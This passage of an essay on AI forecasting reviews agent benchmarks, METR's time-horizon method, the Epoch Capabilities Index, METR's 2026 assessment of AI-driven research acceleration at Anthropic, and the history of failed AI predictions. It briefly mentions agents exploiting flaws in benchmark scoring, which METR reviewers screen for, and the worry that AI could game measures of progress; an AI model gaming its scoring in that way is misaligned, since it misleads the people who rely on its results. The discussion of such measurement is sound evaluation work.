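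The index also covers only part of remote work, since it excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on the index rise, but point out that its tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions. Epoch AI describes an earlier example. Soon after OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

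When Karpathy forecast a "decade of agents" in late 2025, he was talking about agents that could work like an employee. In the year since, agents have covered 40% of the distance from 2.5% to 100% on the Remote Labor Index. The index leaves out much of what employees do, and the last projects may be the hardest, but progress in that year was still faster than the phrase suggests.

### Coding agents and travel agents

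Agents learned to program before they could book flights, although booking travel seems much easier. Some forecasters had expected them to book flights well before they could do an hour of a programmer's work. By the end of 2025 agents could often do that much programming, but Newport could still find one that couldn't get past a drop-down menu.

A difference in what language models can do in principle doesn't seem to explain this. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory perform 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. A forecaster relying on such estimates would have expected agents to arrive in both kinds of work at about the same time.

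Code has practical advantages for agents. It is text, while many websites require the agent to look at the screen and click in the right place. Automatic tests provide a score for reinforcement learning and let an agent find its own errors as it works. If an agent damages the code, the programmer can restore an earlier version. No comparable test shows whether a traveller will like a hotel, and a wrong booking may cost hundreds of euros. In the earlier formula, coding agents therefore have a higher r, the chance of noticing and repairing an error.

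Scores on benchmarks for everyday computer use improved faster than the products did. On OSWorld's simple computer tasks, agents beat the AI Digest respondents' forecast for 2025, but their 73% success rate is too low for someone planning a trip. If booking a flight, a hotel and a car were three independent tasks of this kind, an agent would get all three right only 38% of the time. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had scored 89.3% on part of a later version of the test. At that rate, it would get all three bookings right 71% of the time.

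So in the same period, agents were ahead of forecasts in one domain and behind them in another. The LEAP experts' forecast for software tasks at the end of 2026 was almost out of date by May, while Weil's prediction about hotel bookings had not come true on time. A single average pace ratio for agents would describe neither domain. How much each domain matters to a forecast of human-level AI depends on how the forecaster expects it to be reached. *AI 2027* relies on agents that can do AI research, so slow progress on travel booking hardly affects it. The same delay counts much more against a forecast that agents will take over office work first.

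### Better scaffolding or better models?

Agents improved after 2023 partly because companies wrote better scaffolding and partly because they trained better models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, argues that the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex were responsible for much of the recent change in what AI could do in practice, and that METR's charts missed this change because METR tested models in its own plainer scaffolds.

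METR found no such advantage in a direct comparison. It compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. To allow for luck in the choice of tasks, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

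The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial products, which companies design for people who check on the agent as it works. In METR's tests the agents worked alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user to reply. A product that makes it easy to review and correct an agent's work could be very valuable without improving the agent's score when it works alone. The LessWrong post could therefore be right about programmers' daily experience, and METR could also be right about what the agents can do unaided.

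The results on the Remote Labor Index are harder to interpret, because scaffolding and models usually changed together. In the original paper, GPT-5 scored 1.7% with one scaffold and 0.8% with another, but that is a difference of only two projects out of 240. Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in early 2026, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in July with stronger scaffolding. Running the older model in the newer scaffold would have shown how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

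Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with the same kind of critic. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because its tokens cost more. Most of the gap in completed projects therefore probably came from the model. Fable 5.2 later scored more than twice Fable 5.1's 17.9%, though a change in scaffolding could have contributed.

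The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. OpenAI made a version of GPT-5 specifically for Codex, and METR thinks this version may use that scaffold better than the ordinary GPT-5 does. Training can teach a model to do things that once required scaffolding, such as making a plan or checking a result.

Still, the history since 2023 suggests that agents improved mainly because the models did. AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a modified ReAct loop and achieved little. Less than three years later, Opus 4.5 did as well in a plain ReAct loop as in one of the most popular commercial agents. Enthusiasts in 2023 expected a loop, memory and tools to bring out abilities that GPT-4 already had, but GPT-4 mostly lacked the reliability that long tasks require.

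This weakens the claim that every layer proved harder than its enthusiasts expected. If agents disappointed people mainly because their models were not yet good enough, the failures of agents and the slow progress in pre-training between 2023 and 2025 are partly the same failure. Counting them separately would overstate the evidence against the optimists.

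## Measurements of how fast AI progress is going in 2026

If agents improved mainly because their models did, how fast models improve matters more than how any one product turned out. The two main measures of that speed are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, METR used a version of the index, along with confidential data, to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until October 2025. That was more acceleration than even the strongest optimists had expected by then.

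### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays software engineers, machine learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to complete tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write like this:

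P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.7 would succeed on 81% of one-hour tasks and 24% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 1.1 hours.

These percentages are averages over tasks that suit AI to very different degrees. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

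The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end can distort the fit at the other. Suppose a new agent improves only on very long tasks, and the best-fitting curve now has a horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.5. The agent's calculated 80% horizon falls to about 38 minutes, although it is no worse at short tasks. Forecasts of the 80% horizon, such as the LEAP panel's, are therefore partly forecasts of β.

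*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The results below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
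|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress sped up on both sets of tasks, but METR's estimate of the recent rate depends on which set it uses. With the new tasks, the estimate for one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the growth between them look much steeper.

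| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. By February, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours.

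METR's own extrapolation also underestimated the pace of progress. The 2025 trend implied that AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, in 2030. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours takes 3.8 more doublings. Even at the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, that would happen in February 2028, and at one every 89 days it would happen in January 2027.

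### Where the time horizon becomes unreliable

The latest readings are very imprecise because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is the same as the best estimate for Opus 4.5, so the new reading alone is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was better. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

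METR also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thinks take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates could greatly affect the apparent acceleration. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the measured horizon doubled about every 113 days. If METR overestimated the length of the long tasks enough to double Opus 4.5's horizon, the true doubling time would be 193 days, almost exactly the old trend. One of the original paper's main authors reports in METR (2026) that a colleague has raised this concern.

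In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and its successors passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years required less improvement than it seemed to. This can't explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past that range.

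The measure is also of little use for judging AI's progress at work outside software. According to a METR researcher, horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over, because some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more.

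In November METR published an update that addresses some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which it describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

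Naam found a similar gap within AI companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real OpenAI research tasks that the company's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than expected from extrapolating METR's chart. The gap between the chart and ordinary research was therefore widening, although four months is a short period for judging a trend.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

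The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't require anyone to time people. Epoch AI gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best reproduce the scores models actually got:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates good models from bad ones. Here is an invented example in which s is 0.1 for both benchmarks:

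| Model's ability | Score on an easier benchmark (difficulty 140) | Score on a harder benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

The easier benchmark hardly distinguishes the two best models, but the harder one still does. Epoch AI's index can therefore keep rising after old benchmarks saturate, as long as people keep making harder ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the best models' scores have risen by about 17 points a year.

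The method's weakness is that it is uncertain how much harder one benchmark is than another. If the harder benchmark's true difficulty were 170 instead of 160, a model that scored 50% on it would have an ability of 170 and lead a model at 150 by 20 points instead of 10. The difficulty assumed for hard benchmarks can therefore determine whether progress appears to accelerate.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave several estimates of how much its progress had sped up. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, growth increased 1.9 times, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed one Opus model later, growth increased 4.3 times, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate relied on very few models, so it mostly reflected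 Mythos Preview's strong result.

The growth rate of AI companies' combined revenue can rise even when no company is speeding up, which makes it a misleading sign of acceleration. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the first part of 2026. Over this period OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with 90 units of revenue and grows threefold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Detecting a real acceleration therefore requires following one company over time.

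### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

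The team used Anthropic's records of unreleased models' scores rather than testing the models itself. It dated each model by when most employees could use it, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Outsiders who follow only public releases miss models that may already be helping to build their successors.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times that rate. The public part of the evidence is mainly the AECI:

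| Estimate from the AECI | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is a better guide to the total uncertainty, because METR thought most of the alternatives, which included different assumptions about how hard the tasks were, fitted the data about equally well.

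METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. The main analysis may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The comparison period may also distort the result, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow. If that progress was 20% slower than the company could normally have managed, an acceleration factor of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5.

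METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI caused "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

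Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld information included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

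There is some reason to trust METR anyway, because it had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. In November, it disagreed with one of Anthropic's judgements about its July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

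Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private central estimate was just below two, though the company thought it more likely too high than too low. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because METR and Anthropic used much of the same data.

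### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used it to revise their forecasts. They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One simple way to get about this figure is to attribute 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Total acceleration | AI's part, if it caused 50% | AI's part, if it caused 80% |
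|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Anthropic reached an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, 19 months after *AI 2027* was published. The scenario reaches that level five months later, at 24 months, so progress on this measure was about 1.26 times as fast as predicted. In February, an assessment of the scenario had found that AI's effect on research was the category furthest behind, at about 0.17 times the predicted pace.

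It was also much higher than the group's own forecasting model had predicted. In August, the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR's central estimate is right, the strongest optimists greatly underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research.

A result that was so unlikely under a model can also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster expected an acceleration of 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and thinks the new estimate of 1.7 could easily be off by about 35% in either direction. If the forecaster fully trusts the old model, Bayes' rule gives a combined estimate of only about 1.35. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable if they already had little confidence in it. They had several ideas about what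 was wrong with it but reached no strong conclusion.

One of their new forecasts used only the old model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because that rules out many of the simulations in which AI's effect grows fastest.

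| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

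The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and a mistake about that company would affect most of them at once. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. They gave between a 35% and a 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Like the August forecasts, these estimates assume no deliberate slowdown.

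### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra attributes progress to more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and growth in training compute stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). She uses a range of two to three times.

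Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows as before, researchers must work nine times as fast (3 squared) for methods to improve three times as fast. At the lower end of Cotra's range, they must work four times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the required speedup at perhaps ten times.

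That is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in informal emoji polls on Slack, where they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR considered this very loose evidence, and the experienced programmers in its 2025 trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

How much researchers' speed affects overall progress is also very uncertain. In April, when staff reported working four times as fast, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a speedup roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. By that estimate, even a true 12-fold speedup would be far too small for AI alone to have doubled progress.

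Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew his earlier support for METR's findings, partly because he now found such large speedups from AI implausible. He had assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. In the model he used, that is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers, because extra researchers get in each other's way and also need computing power. This implies that Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best AI, and he doubted that the researchers would agree.

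OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 and an acceleration in overall progress of 1.10 to 1.12. The comparison excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect of AI must be larger. Tadepalli also expected the true figure to be somewhat higher.

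Tadepalli thought the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments could explain much of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but he pointed out that it did not rule this out for experimental compute. If experimental compute were twice its usual level, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast. Some increase is likely, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more computing power.

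Multiplying the two effects gives about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.11). This matches METR's estimate with all developers included, but leaves much of a full doubling unexplained. Tadepalli's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI caused 80% of the acceleration than to believe that other factors explain all of it. Some of the extra experimental compute might also be an indirect effect of AI, since it is worth buying only because AI lets researchers use it.

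Google DeepMind's recent progress also counts against the idea that AI-driven research now decides which company leads. Its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks in November, although many people, including Tadepalli, had assumed OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better internal models. Tadepalli argues that DeepMind shouldn't have been able to catch up if internal AI mattered so much. But public models are only indirect evidence of what each company has internally, so the gap between internal models could still be large.

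### Whether the evidence was visible earlier

METR's conclusion did not surprise Mowshowitz (2026), who discussed it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more.) In its documentation for Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz was more surprised that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

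Greenblatt's prediction would be nearly right if the lower estimate of total acceleration, 1.4, is correct, because attributing 80% of that acceleration to AI gives 1.31. The size of every forecaster's error, including the AI Futures Project's, therefore depends on the same uncertain measurement.

Mowshowitz is right that anyone who trusted Anthropic's statements could have revised their forecast months earlier. But a company has commercial reasons to exaggerate how fast it is improving, so someone who distrusted Anthropic could reasonably wait for an outside check. The public models were also consistent with Mythos Preview being a single jump in otherwise normal progress. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

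Tadepalli complains that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". After METR's report, some people wrote online that the results made them feel physically ill. A forecaster who would move a predicted date a year earlier on learning that progress has doubled should also be ready to move it later on learning that progress has barely changed. OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's return are evidence that it has barely changed, but they attracted much less attention than METR's report.

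*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

### Patel's change of view

Patel argued in December 2025 that human-level AI was not close, but he changed his mind during the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

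He cites METR's findings and the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it helps.

Progress in mathematics affected Patel's view most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics, where researchers want to understand ideas, because AI companies mainly want methods that improve training, whether or not anyone understands why they work. He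 also thinks much AI research is persistently trying combinations of known ideas, which current models do well.

The comparison probably makes AI research look easier than it is. A computer can check many proofs with little computation, but testing a new training method can require an expensive training run. Brinsa writes that at Anthropic, an experiment prepared in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

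In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost every job, and gives his video editor's job as an example. But he now accepts an argument he found implausible in 2025, that AI may need to be good only at AI research.

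Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that much of the work is defining a measure of progress that AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argued that public training data improved mainly through better filtering and model-generated data, both of which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields.

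METR's November tests support Wu on one point, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the tests used public models, and AI companies have stronger ones. Patel's reply would also still hold if people kept designing the measures and AI did the rest, although progress would still depend on how fast people work.

### From faster research to superhuman AI

METR measured the speed of progress at one company. When AI surpasses people also depends on how much progress remains, which nobody has measured. The following table lists different amounts of remaining progress, in years at the old rate, and shows how long each would take.

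| Remaining progress, at the old rate | At twice the old rate | At twice the old rate now, with the rate doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 3.0 years |
| 40 years | 20 years | 3.9 years |

If the rate stays at twice its old level, an optimist and a sceptic who both accept METR's result can still make forecasts 15 years apart, but if the acceleration compounds, their forecasts differ by less than two years. The most important question is therefore whether faster research will lead to further speedups.

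There is little evidence on whether AI progress will keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. A year of faster progress is also too short to show whether a rate that has doubled once will keep doubling.

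Tadepalli also points out that METR's evidence is limited to AI research on well-specified tasks. It gives many people with late forecasts no reason to change their view, because they already accept that AI may automate such research. They expect AI to have trouble in fields where data are hard to collect and success is hard to score.

Forecasters who know all of this evidence still disagree. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gives a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given the correct outcome more than 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did (50/20). If it doesn't, Erdil will have given the correct outcome more than 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did (80/50).

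## Whether past over-optimism should discount today's forecasts

Many people would give little weight to a forecast of superhuman AI by 2028, even after a year of unusually fast progress, because AI researchers have been predicting such machines since the 1950s. The strength of this argument depends on what the earlier forecasters predicted and whether the cause of their mistakes still affects forecasters.

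### What the pioneers predicted

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the prediction, which gives a pace ratio of 0.25. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, so his date had slipped by 16 years in eight years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

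Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and traced predictions like these to their original sources. He concluded that the early optimism was real but that people often exaggerate it. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in driving earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI.

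The boldest quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what people in the field believed. Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median forecast was about 42 years, or 2014. That was too early, but its pace ratio could still be as high as 0.78 (42 years divided by the 54 that have passed), while the ratio for Good's 1962 forecast can be at most 0.25 (16 divided by 64). The typical computer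 scientist was therefore much less wrong than the people whose predictions became famous.

People also tend to remember more waves of failed predictions than there were. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser thinks this excitement was mostly about useful products. A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where they warned one another against overselling.

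Tracing quotations can't show what most early researchers thought, because most of their papers included no predicted dates and doubters had less reason to raise the subject. Still, some doubters spoke up. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965. Muehlhauser found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but admits he can't be sure it would have persuaded him at the time.

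### A database of 95 forecasts

The best-known statistical study is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

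About a third of the forecasts that the study classed as expert (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which weakly supports the old joke that AI is always 20 years off. The study found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from misreading a spreadsheet. The column taken to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, so Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong agreed and redid the comparison. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of forecasts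 were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

The study also found that 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that newer forecasts might suffer from the same biases. But those 15 had all failed because human-level AI had not arrived yet, so the resemblance shows only that people kept predicting it would arrive in a similar number of years. It doesn't show that the newer dates are wrong.

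In the cleaned-up version of AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which has 65 forecasts, all six made before 1980 predicted AI sooner than the dataset's median of 30 years. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5^6), so the earliest public forecasters probably were unusually optimistic. But six forecasts is a very small sample, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that respondents to a larger early survey did not share their optimism.

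The people in the dataset are also a narrow group. By Muehlhauser's count, five of the 65 forecasts came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. A member of the futurist circle co-founded MIRI, which paid for the search. A search by people from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

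### Self-driving cars and Brooks's scorecard

Self-driving cars are a more recent example of missed predictions, and the evidence is better. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks charted the dates by which carmakers, their suppliers and taxi companies had promised self-driving cars. By the start of 2024, 17 of those dates had passed and six were still to come. According to Brooks (2024), the companies had missed all 17.

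Brooks recorded the promises before anyone knew how they would turn out, so he couldn't have picked them for having failed. But the companies were working on the same technology and watching one another, so the 17 misses are closer to one large mistake than to 17 separate ones. Brooks also notes that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said every year since 2014 that full self-driving would arrive "this year". This clearly fits the middle version of the claim, in which the same person repeatedly makes the same error.

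On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judges that they held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

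In most of these predictions, Brooks said only that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. A prediction of "not before 2028" is correct if the event comes in 2028, in 2090 or never, so this format rewards caution and doesn't show how late he expected the event to be. He also chose the questions, and many of them concern vehicles, robots and rockets, which companies have to build and test in the physical world.

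Brooks also grades his own predictions, which has meant deciding what counts as driverless. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but its staff can give the cars instructions remotely. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymos sent requests for help at once that they blocked junctions. Brooks therefore doesn't consider them truly driverless.

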